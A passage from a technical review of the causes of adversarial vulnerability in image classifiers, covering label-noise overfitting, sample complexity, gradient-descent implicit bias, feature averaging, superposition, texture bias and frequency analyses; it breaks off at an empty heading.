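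We can reproduce the effect with a linear classifier. We take 1,000 such images, 100 of them mislabelled, and start with the average pixel value as the score, which is about +1 for white and −1 for black. To move a mislabelled white image from +1 to −1, we subtract a multiple of that image's noise pattern from the weights. We first remove the pattern's average so that overall brightness doesn't change the correction's effect. The pattern's squared length is about 10.2, so the multiple is 2/10.2, or about 0.2. Noise patterns from different images are almost at right angles, so each correction has little effect on any other image's score.

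After 100 corrections, the classifier matches nearly all its training labels. It still identifies the colour of about 99.7% of new images, because the corrections typically move their scores by only 0.36. But the absolute values of the weights add up to about 280, so an attacker who moves each input value by 0.01 in the worst direction shifts the score by 2.8. That is enough to change the classifier's answer for almost every image. Before the corrections, the same attack would have shifted the score by 0.01.

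In this example, overfitting ruins robustness while barely affecting test accuracy. A good test score is therefore weak evidence that a network hasn't memorised chance patterns in its training set. However, the example has far more label noise than a carefully labelled photo dataset. It also can't explain the permuted-label results, because the noise patterns the model memorises don't help it classify new images.

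### More examples for robustness than for accuracy

A training set can be large enough for accuracy but too small for robustness, even with correct labels and the best possible learning method. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for two classes with bell-shaped distributions, opposite centres θ and −θ, and equal noise on every value.

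Suppose there are 3,072 values, each entry of θ is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4. A single value is then weak evidence of the class, but one labelled example is enough to build a good classifier, whose weights are the example multiplied by its label. These weights equal the true centre θ plus noise four times its size. The classifier still gets about 99.96% of new points right, because the noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in a new point, and their products mostly cancel when summed.

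An attacker can choose the direction of each change according to the sign of its weight, so the effects of the noise add up instead of cancelling. If the attacker can change each input value by up to 0.5, this classifier's accuracy falls to about 1.5%. Averaging ten labelled examples reduces the noise in the weights from 4 to 1.3, and accuracy under the same attack rises above 99%. A robust rule therefore existed, but one example didn't determine the centre precisely enough to find it.

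Schmidt and colleagues proved how this gap grows with the number of values n. They let the noise grow as n^(1/4), which keeps one example sufficient for ordinary accuracy. For an L∞ budget ε that is not too small, averaging gives a robust classifier once the number of examples reaches a constant times

ε² √n

For centres drawn at random, no learning method can do much better. With fewer than ε²√n / log n examples, up to a constant factor, any method's error under attack is close to one half, about the same as always giving one label. The proof needs only one perturbation per class, so the same perturbations work against different classifiers.

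How many extra examples robustness requires depends on the kind of data. In a second problem, every value is +1 or −1, and each matches the class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every value to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs no extra examples to be robust. Most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, and adding a rounding step there gave nearly the best robustness known at the time against changes of 0.1.

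CIFAR-10 has no such shortcut. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a large network on it, and the network resisted attack on nearly all the training images but only 47% of the test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%, so robustness generalised much worse than ordinary accuracy. On SVHN, a dataset of photos of house numbers, adding training images stopped improving ordinary accuracy well before it stopped improving robust accuracy.

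Both results fit the theory, but they concern adversarial training, which tries to find a robust rule. An ordinary network would probably stay fragile even with much more data, since more photographs also make it easier to learn fragile patterns that predict the label. Extra data also doesn't always close the gap in ordinary accuracy between adversarially trained networks and others. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes a proof by Chen and colleagues that more data can widen it. Computation may be another obstacle, as Daniely cites work by Bubeck and colleagues on cases where robust learning requires more computation.

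### The solutions that gradient descent finds

A network trained on enough clean data may still be fragile because of the solution gradient descent reaches. Researchers call gradient descent's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others its implicit bias, and usually study it to explain why networks generalise well.

For networks like those above, Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, worked out where training leads once every training image has the right label. They assumed the logistic or a similar loss and infinitely small steps, known as gradient flow. The weights grow for ever, but their proportions settle towards a solution of

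minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training image

where θ is the list of all the weights and N(x) is the score. More exactly, they settle at a point that passes the standard first-order test for a solution, which may not be the best one.

For a linear classifier, the smallest weights that give every image a score of at least 1 also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest image. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, showed that this stops being true with one hidden layer. In their simplest example, there are n training images at right angles to each other, each of length √n, half of them labelled +1 and half −1. Two networks both have one hidden unit per image and give every image a score of exactly +1 or −1:

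| | Weights of the unit for image xᵢ | Constant added to the unit's input | Change that can flip a label, n = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network | 2xᵢ/n | −1 | At least 27.7 |
| Network with smaller weights | xᵢ/n | 0 | 2.8 |

In the robust network, the constant −1 keeps each unit switched off unless the input is close to that unit's image. A small change to one image therefore affects only one unit. Dropping the constants saves weight in the other network but leaves every unit on the verge of switching on. An attacker can add a little of every image from the opposite class and switch on half the units at once. A change of size 2.8 is enough however large n is, while the change the robust network can withstand grows as √n/2.

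Vardi and colleagues proved that gradient flow converges to fragile networks whenever the training images are close enough to orthogonal to one another and both labels are reasonably common. With m training images of dimension n, a change of order √(n/m) flips the predicted label of any of them, at any network width. But the proof covers only the training images, and there can be at most about n/3 of them. In experiments with far more random points than the theorem allows, a single change still flipped all the points with the lowest scores, which made up at least 92% of the total.

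*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new images. Its data form K clusters, each with one label, whose centres have length √n and are nearly at right angles to each other. Gradient flow reaches a network that labels new points correctly, but a change of order √(n/K) flips almost all of those labels, even though a network exists that withstands changes of size √n/8. The change combines all the cluster centres, with signs given by their labels. Apart from its sign, the same change works for every point and for every network that training can reach. This transfer between networks follows from the data and the training method together, and leftover random weights couldn't produce it.

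The conditions are so strict that they allow at most nine clusters when each image has 3,072 values and the clusters have a radius of about 1 and centres about 78 apart.

### Averaging features that would be robust on their own

Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that each hidden unit in these networks learns the average of all the cluster centres in its class. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Feature Averaging* for a closely related set-up with exactly perpendicular centres and very small starting weights. Their proof covers a finite number of ordinary gradient steps, not just the limit of endless training.

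Averaging makes a network easier to fool. If every centre has length 1, a network with a separate unit for each centre can withstand changes of up to about 0.71, half the distance between two centres. A network that averages the centres can be fooled by a change of about 1/√K, because an attacker can move a point slightly away from every centre of its own class and slightly towards every centre of the other. That change is 0.32 for ten clusters and 0.03 for a thousand. Each centre is a robust feature, and their average predicts the label just as well but is far easier to reverse. Training can therefore produce a useful, non-robust feature from robust ones.

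More detailed labels can prevent this. Li, Pan and colleagues proved that when a network is trained to predict the cluster instead of the class, gradient descent learns the centres separately and produces a classifier that is about as robust as possible. They also constructed a fragile network that predicts every cluster correctly, so the labels alone don't guarantee robustness.

They tested the idea by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. A ResNet18 trained on all ten labels distinguished the two groups more robustly than one trained only on the group labels, and the same was true for odd and even digits in MNIST. Ten labels are still far from enough, since ordinary CIFAR-10 networks trained on them have a robust accuracy of about zero at the usual perturbation budgets. The theory is also far from practical conditions, because the proof requires the number of dimensions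 to grow at least as fast as K¹⁰. In an experiment with artificial data, though, averaging already appeared with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

Another remedy is to change the hidden units. Min and Vidal multiplied each ReLU output by a power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's weights. A unit that averages five perpendicular centres has a cosine of 0.45 with each of them, so multiplying by the squared cosine cuts its response to a fifth, while a unit aligned with one centre keeps its full response to that centre. In their experiments, these units learned the separate centres, and small networks built from them were also much more robust on real datasets. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, report that Min and Vidal have since proved that gradient flow finds robust solutions with such units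 on clustered data.

Smorodinsky and colleagues studied a case where gradient descent does move toward the most robust solution. A network with two ReLU units is trained on two points, −1 and +1, so the best boundary is at 0. The boundary's position is a fraction whose numerator settles at a value set by the starting weights, while its denominator grows only as the logarithm of the number of training steps, t. The boundary's distance from 0 therefore shrinks as 1/ln t. Its distance after 1,000 steps is halved by about a million steps and halved again by about a trillion. Even when gradient descent favors the robust solution, the random starting weights can still affect the boundary for as long as anyone is likely to train the network.

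### The same training on different images

Any explanation based on training has to fit the earlier finding that ordinary training on images matched to a robust network gives partial robustness. Engstrom and colleagues cite Nakkiran's squares dataset as further evidence that the data matter, because standard networks trained on it are robust when there is no label noise or overfitting.

Leftover weights are unlikely to be the main reason why ordinary CIFAR-10 networks fail at L2 changes as small as 0.25, though they could still matter at larger ones. A network trained on the matched images also starts from random weights, yet it withstands changes of 0.25 far more often than a network trained on the original images. This inference assumes that its leftover weights are about as large as usual, which should be true unless the matched images vary in many more directions.

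Feature averaging fits more easily, because what a network averages depends on which patterns in its training images predict the label. The matched images should contain fewer fragile patterns that do so, so gradient descent has less to build a fragile rule from. But a network trained on them is much less robust than an adversarially trained one. Some of that difference may come from fragile patterns that remain in the matched images, and some from ordinary training turning robust patterns into a fragile rule.

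## Interference between features stored in the same dimensions

Feature averaging can make a network fragile even when it has enough dimensions to keep its features separate, but many networks may not have enough. ResNet18 computes its thousand ImageNet scores from a layer of 512 numbers, and at most 512 directions in that layer can be at right angles to one another. A layer can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Some researchers think superposition explains why small changes to an image can alter the label a network gives it.

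Suppose a layer stores each feature i as a direction vᵢ of length 1, and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is present in an image. The layer's output is then h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, and a later layer can read feature j by multiplying h by vⱼ:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + (the sum, over every other feature i, of aᵢ × (vⱼ·vᵢ))

The first term is the feature's own strength. The rest is interference from the other features in the image, each weighted by its overlap with vⱼ. If all the directions were at right angles, the interference would be zero.

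Suppose a layer with 400 dimensions stores 2,001 features. Random directions in 400 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√400, or 0.05, so suppose also that "wheel" has an overlap of +0.05 with 1,000 of the other features and −0.05 with the other 1,000. An ordinary photograph contains few of these features, perhaps ten, each with a strength of 1. Even if all ten overlaps are positive, they add only 0.5 to the reading for "wheel". The later layer can subtract 0.5 from every reading and replace negative results with zero, which removes the interference and still detects a real wheel.

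Suppose an attacker takes a picture with none of these features and raises the 1,000 features that overlap positively with "wheel" by 0.02 each. The interference is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1, the same value a real wheel would produce.

The attacker gains less if the limit is on the L2 size of the change to the features. Adding the wheel alone takes a change of size 1, while the best mixture of changes to all 2,001 features takes 0.41. For random directions, this advantage grows only roughly as the square root of the number of features per dimension, so a single layer would need very heavy superposition to make a strong feature fragile in this way.

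### Small networks with a known set of features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper mainly about why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. In their small networks, vulnerability to tiny input changes more than tripled as superposition formed. They pointed out that more data wouldn't help, because superposition is the best solution when features are rarely present. They were hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks superposition explains.

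Following Bengio, they also suggested that storing features as directions, whether or not the directions overlap, may allow non-local generalisation. A later layer that has learned to use the "wheel" direction can use it for any picture with a wheel, however far apart the pictures are in pixel distance. Superposition, a separate property, lets a layer hold more of these directions but makes them interfere with each other.

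Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, took this further. They trained networks to squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Rare features seldom interfere with each other, so a network can afford to store more of them. Gorton and Lewis used this to vary superposition. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present anywhere from always to 10% of the time. Their measure of superposition was the number of features per dimension, estimated as the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of dimensions. (Their printed formula divides by the number of features, which seems to be a slip.)

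They then attacked each network with input changes whose L2 length was up to 10% of the average input's. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The dip makes sense because each feature then overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has little interference to combine.

Making features rarer also changes the data, so the rise in vulnerability might have had another cause. To check this, Gorton and Lewis trained networks adversarially on the same kinds of data. These networks were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the average overlap was about twice as large without adversarial training. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension, so the arrangement of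 the features also seems to matter.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tested which features adversarial training removes. He made 30 of the 100 features strong, with values up to 6, and 70 weak, with values up to 0.2. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features every time, while ordinary training sometimes kept all 100. He equates the weak features with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues.

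This result is unsurprising given the set-up. I estimate from his settings that the attack budget was about 0.9 or more, over four times the largest value a weak feature could take. An attacker could therefore overwrite any weak feature directly, with or without interference. Adversarial training may reduce superposition as a side effect of discarding features that were fragile anyway.

### Attacks through an unrelated class

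Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied a classification task in which the true label is always known. Each input is a list of numbers, and each number is evidence for one of k classes. The correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. The network has to pass everything through a bottleneck of m dimensions, where m is smaller than k:

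h = Wₑx

score for class c = w_c·h

The correct label can be recalculated after any change, so an attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's label but not the correct one.

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score for class t relative to the score for class s. A change δ moves the difference between the two scores by (w_t − w_s)·Wₑδ. For a given L2 size, this is largest when

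δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

For example, suppose a network stores evidence for three classes in two dimensions, using the directions (1, 0) for class 1, (0, 1) for class 2 and (0.71, −0.71) for class 3, and reads it with the same directions. An input with one unit of evidence for class 2 and none for the others gets scores of 0, 1 and −0.71. For moving this input towards class 1, the formula gives changes to the evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions 1, −1 and 1.41. The largest change is to the evidence for class 3, which is neither the old label nor the new one.

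A change of length 0.5 turns the evidence into 0.25, 0.75 and 0.35. The scores for classes 1 and 2 are now both 0.5, and a slightly larger change makes the network predict class 1, although class 2 still has about three times as much evidence. If each class had its own dimension, the scores would equal the evidence, and the prediction could change only when the correct answer did.

Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula with the changes that PGD found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula for this linear network is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows gradients whether or not any features overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in their survey, *Feature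 Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

The control experiments are more convincing. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two dimensions and an L2 budget of 0.2, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight, though having more classes also makes the task harder. When the researchers forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the network's evidence for that class.

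### Why attacks might transfer

The same task suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If we rotate all the feature directions in one network together, their overlaps don't change, and neither does the best attack. Two networks should therefore share adversarial examples if their features overlap in the same pattern, even if their weights are quite different.

Stevinson and colleagues changed how often evidence for different classes appeared together, then trained networks from different random starts. When the classes were independent, each network arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. Linking the classes in pairs raised this to 33%. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often appeared together, the networks converged on nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

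Ilyas and colleagues argued that attacks transfer between networks because the networks learn the same non-robust features from the same data. In the 5% case, attacks rarely transferred even though the networks had learned the same task from the same kind of data. On the interference account, attacks transfer because the data influence which features a network stores close together.

### Image classifiers with and without a bottleneck

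The researchers then trained vision transformers, a type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with a bottleneck of m dimensions just before the ten class scores. For each successful attack, they used the gradient to calculate how much the pixel changes should change each class score. They compared these values with the overlaps between the class directions for the eight classes other than the old and new labels. A high correlation means that the overlaps predict the attack's side effects on those eight classes.

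| Bottleneck dimensions | Average overlap between class directions | Correlation with side effects | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD, L∞ budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

A similar pattern appeared without a bottleneck. As weight decay increased, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the last layer fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

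Some of this correlation is built in because, with two dimensions, all ten class scores depend on the same two numbers. An attack that raises one score will therefore almost always move the others in a predictable way. The correlation also describes how an attack affects the other scores, not how easily it succeeds.

The last column of the table suggests that overlap between class directions explains little of these networks' fragility. Going from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap by four fifths, but accuracy under attack rose by only about 2 percentage points. As a share of the images each network originally labelled correctly, accuracy under attack fell from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that the vulnerability doesn't come from a general loss of capacity, since the wider bottleneck did improve accuracy on blurred or noisy images. That seems right,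 but the figures also suggest that most of the vulnerability arises before the final layer. Interference between features in earlier layers could still be responsible. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attacker could exploit this interference at each layer, so small errors build up through the network.

### Estimating superposition inside trained networks

Nobody has a list of the features in those earlier layers, so researchers estimate them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large set of directions and is trained to rebuild each of a layer's outputs from only a few of them. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 networks for ImageNet, some of them adversarially trained. With the same number of directions per output, the autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as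 a sign of less superposition, because a layer with more overlapping features should be harder to rebuild. They also found that, in the last group of layers, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many learned directions as ordinary images did.

This evidence is indirect. The experiment changed robustness and estimated superposition, so it can't show that less superposition makes a real network more robust. Reconstruction could also improve because robust networks have simpler or more regular outputs, even if their features overlap just as much. Gorton and Lewis say they couldn't think of such an alternative, but Shi and colleagues count untested alternatives as a weakness of the result. The extra active directions have another possible explanation too, since an autoencoder trained on ordinary images may simply need more directions to describe unusual ones. (The layer widths given in the paper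 are those of ResNet50, which leaves some doubt about the set-up.)

A different measure gave mixed results. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculated each learned direction's share pᵢ of the total activity and defined the effective number of features as

F = exp( −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …) )

F, the effective number of features, is 4 for four features with equal shares and 2.8 for three features with shares of 50%, 25% and 25%. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should lower F. It often lowered F on tasks with ten classes, by up to 60%, but on tasks with only two classes F rose to as much as twice its original value. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest ones. Adversarial training was more likely to increase the number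 of features in wider networks.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, which contradicts the simple version of the hypothesis. But the feature count F depends on how well the autoencoder works, and it doesn't measure how features overlap. Gorton and Lewis had already shown that small networks with the same number of features per dimension can differ in robustness.

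### Useful features attacked through unrelated ones

In the wheel example, an attack adds faint traces of a thousand other features, each useful for recognizing something else, and leaves the wheel feature almost unchanged. The mixture would look like noise because the added features have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. This would explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise even if people could recognize every feature a network uses.

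Interference also complicates the distinction between sensitivity and reliance, because a network's decision about whether there is a wheel can be sensitive to features it relies on only for other decisions. The same pattern in the image could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the others and fragile in one that doesn't. Robustness would then depend partly on how a network stores a feature, whereas Ilyas and colleagues treat a feature as a function of the image and define robustness as a property of that function. Goodfellow and colleagues' point that small changes add up still applies, but to features instead of pixels.

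Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition also explains how a network can learn to classify real photographs from mislabelled, perturbed ones, because the perturbations contain combinations of useful features. This explanation works well enough for random labels, but the results with permuted labels are harder to explain. A feature read through interference is like Goh's mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one, and in the permuted set the robust part is still paired with the wrong label. To explain the 43.7% accuracy, the interfering features would have to help predict the target class and be weak enough for a small change to reverse.

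*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that store which words appear in a piece of internet text, and found that treating interference only as noise to filter out is incomplete when features tend to occur together. If a network stores related features close together, each can serve as evidence for the others. An attack through these features would then carry information about the target class, but explaining it would again depend on fragile features that predict the label.

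### Primary cause or one cause among several

Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause them, and say they haven't shown it to be necessary. The weaker claim is well supported because, in their task, attacks appeared when classes had to share dimensions and disappeared when they didn't.

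Adversarial examples don't always require superposition. A linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s has them too, even though it computes a single score directly from the pixels and so has no hidden layer in which features could overlap. For deep networks, Shi and colleagues regard it as unresolved whether the mechanism is necessary and how common it is.

Testing the stronger claim, that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability, requires an experiment that changes the overlap between features inside an image classifier and leaves the rest of its training alone. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes a similar method for language models, which fine-tunes them so that their features stay nearly at right angles without losing performance on the task. The paper also raises the question of whether this would reduce adversarial vulnerability. If the stronger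 claim is right, applying the same constraint to the middle layers of an ordinary image classifier should make it much more robust without adversarial training.

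## What the brittle features look like and what adversarial training changes

Networks can learn to classify real photographs from patterns that a tiny change to the image reverses, but the experiments that establish this don't show what the patterns are. Researchers have looked for them in textures, in detail too fine for people to see, and in small parts of the shapes that people use to recognize objects.

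### Texture and shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks recognize objects by shape or by texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the textures of another, to make 1,280 images, such as one of a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks sorted the images into 16 categories. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of those from ResNet-50, a standard network.

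Small patches also carry enough information to do well on ImageNet. A BagNet is a network that can't relate distant parts of a picture to each other. Limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, a BagNet still had the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings and retrained both networks on the repainted images. Top-five accuracy on these images was 10.0% for the BagNet and 79.0% for ResNet-50. The retrained ResNet-50's answers on the mixed images also matched the shape 81% of the time, so the reliance on texture came largely from the training images.

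Many people took this to mean that networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the mixed images were an unfair test. The borrowed texture filled the background as well as the object, and it often brought colours and bits of outline with it. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects. And a network that relies on texture when the two conflict might still need shape to classify an ordinary photograph.

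They therefore measured reliance by removing one kind of information at a time. To disrupt overall shape they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, and to disrupt local shape they used a 6 × 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges reduced the texture, and converting to grey removed the colour. The table gives the share of original accuracy that remained:

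| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP (trained on images and captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Shuffling would hardly affect a network that used only texture, since each piece keeps its surface pattern. The basic ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy, so it seems to rely on contours and object parts that the finer grid breaks up. But shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, and modern training often includes altered images that may prepare a network for them. The texture filter is also much weaker than the shuffling. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, it leaves about half of the texture, so the 80% understates how much accuracy the network would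 lose without any texture.

A second, quite different test also suggests that the original result overstated the role of texture. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) made separate images that show only a shape or only a texture, and scored each network by how high it ranked the right label among all its classes. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the mixed images. The new figure depends on which classes they chose, ten with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures.

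### Local in the picture, but not in input space

Even a strong preference for texture wouldn't explain adversarial examples by itself. Suppose a network measures texture as the average difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels, a local feature.

Whether a texture is brittle depends on its contrast. In a photograph of linen, neighbouring pixels might differ by 4 steps out of 255. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 steps, the usual limit, can erase the weave by moving each pixel 2 steps. The same attacker can give a photograph of smooth paper, in which neighbouring pixels don't differ at all, a weave four times as strong as the linen's. A small change to the input can therefore remove or create this feature. A zebra's stripes might differ by 200 steps, which the attacker could only reduce to 184. Most of the textures that Geirhos and colleagues used, such as elephant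 skin, are also easy to see.

Texture can also support non-local generalisation. If a zebra's stripes shift by the width of one stripe, every pixel in the striped area changes by 200 steps, but a texture feature stays nearly the same. A network can use that feature to recognise zebras in photographs that are far apart in pixel distance.

### Detail that people can't see

If brittle features have low contrast, they may be in an image's fine detail, which is usually much fainter than its broad areas of light and colour. A Fourier transform separates the two by rewriting the image as a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies for the broad areas and high frequencies for the fine detail.

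Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested ImageNet networks on images with the low frequencies removed. People see almost nothing in these images without added contrast, but the networks classified more than 50% of them correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among a thousand classes. When the researchers instead kept only the low frequencies, which left little more than blobs of colour, networks still scored above 30%.

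In the permuted-label experiment, a trained network produced the perturbations, so some of the information in them might have come from that network. Yin's team used only a fixed filter, which can't add information about the classes. Their result therefore shows that photographs contain patterns that people barely see and that predict the label. They didn't test whether an attacker could reverse those patterns with a small perturbation, though this is likely because the patterns are faint.

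It is less clear how much ordinary networks use high-frequency patterns. *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) shows eight CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet18 labelled correctly from the high frequencies alone but wrongly from the low frequencies alone, even though the low-frequency versions look almost unchanged to a person. These are chosen examples, and the paper's broader results suggest that low frequencies are more useful for classification. Networks trained only on high frequencies classified 9% to 20% of ordinary test images correctly, depending on the cut-off, while networks trained only on low frequencies classified 62% to 77% correctly.

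This result is compatible with the 50% on ImageNet because the tests used different kinds of images. Yin and colleagues tested their networks on filtered images, while Wang and colleagues used complete ones, which contain strong low frequencies that were absent from the high-frequency networks' training images. A network can learn to use a faint pattern and still fail when a much stronger signal masks it.

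### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

Adversarial perturbations often look like fine static, and several early defences tried to remove them by blurring or compressing the image. Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations for an ordinary network are spread fairly evenly over all frequencies. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, so the perturbations are high-frequency only by comparison. An attacker who knows about such a defence can look for perturbations in the frequencies it lets through.

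Which frequencies matter also depends on the images. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affect a network's top score. These were mainly high for CIFAR-10 and low to middle for ImageNet. In a separate test, removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on ImageNet. Many of the claims about high frequencies came from experiments on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide.

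The frequencies at which perturbations do damage also depend on the architecture. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) restored the frequencies of adversarial CIFAR-10 images step by step, from low to high. With convolutional networks, accuracy first rose to about 40% because the picture became clearer, then fell to zero as the finer parts of the perturbation returned. With vision transformers, the perturbation began to do damage at lower frequencies. Low frequencies can do harm even for CIFAR-10. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that perturbations still work after a filter removes either their lowest or their highest frequencies.

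A more direct test is to change which frequencies a network uses and see whether its robustness changes. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) started with networks from earlier work that had become more robust by learning to match recordings of human brain activity. Across these networks and several controls, robustness rose with the share of perturbation energy between 28 and 56 cycles per image (rank correlation 0.98), a middle band that people depend on to recognize objects.

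Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to favour chosen frequencies by scrambling all the others in 30% or 50% of the training images. Favouring the middle band made the networks less robust, despite the correlation. Favouring the low frequencies helped a little at best, though it shifted the networks' frequency use far more than the brain recordings had. So the frequencies a network uses seem to be mostly a side effect of whatever makes it robust. A band of frequencies can contain both robust and brittle patterns, and training a network to favour that band doesn't determine which of them it uses.

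### Small parts of patterns that people use

Perhaps the brittle patterns aren't separate from the visible ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguish three kinds of feature:

- Type A features are robust and respond to things people recognize, such as the shape of a dog.
- Type B features are brittle and respond to small parts of those things, such as the texture of a dog's nose.
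- Type C features are brittle and respond to quirks of the dataset that merely happen to go with the label.

A perturbation that alters only the faint details behind a Type B feature would look like noise, even though the feature normally helps to detect a dog. To find out whether networks learn such features, the researchers combined two methods from Ilyas and colleagues. They trained networks on perturbed images with random or permuted labels, so the networks had to learn from brittle features. They then tested these networks on images matched to a robust network, in which only the robust network's features should predict the label. Type C features should be useless on those images, but Type B features should still work because the images contain the robust patterns they are part of.

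These are the accuracies when the robust network had trained with an L2 budget of 0.5:

| Training labels | CIFAR-10, original test images | CIFAR-10, matched images | Nine ImageNet groups, original test images | Nine ImageNet groups, matched images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no perturbation | 94.1% | 69.2% | 94.8% | 54.6% |
| Random targets | 46.8% | 23.4% | 49.2% | 28.6% |
| Permuted targets | 21.9% | 14.3% | 38.3% | 24.4% |

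Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11% on the ImageNet groups. The row for permuted targets matters most, because any robust feature the network learned would push it towards wrong answers. In that row, accuracy on matched images is clearly above chance on ImageNet and only slightly above it on CIFAR-10.

This supports the idea that some brittle features belong to visible patterns. It doesn't show that most do, and the test depends on the matched images containing no independent brittle patterns. But a robust network still makes many mistakes under attack, so some of its features must be partly brittle, and matching an image to that network would copy those features too.

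Springer and colleagues also found that an ordinary network scored 79.9% on images matched to a very slightly robust network, trained with a budget of 1/16, but only 58.3% on images matched to another ordinary network. Slight adversarial training apparently removes features peculiar to one network and keeps those that networks share. Perturbations made for an ordinary network rarely caused other networks to output a label the attacker had chosen, while perturbations made for the slightly robust network did so far more often. This advantage shrank with larger training budgets. The features that make attacks transfer may therefore be only mildly brittle, so that very small changes to the image don't disrupt them but the attacker's larger changes do.

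### What adversarial training does to a network

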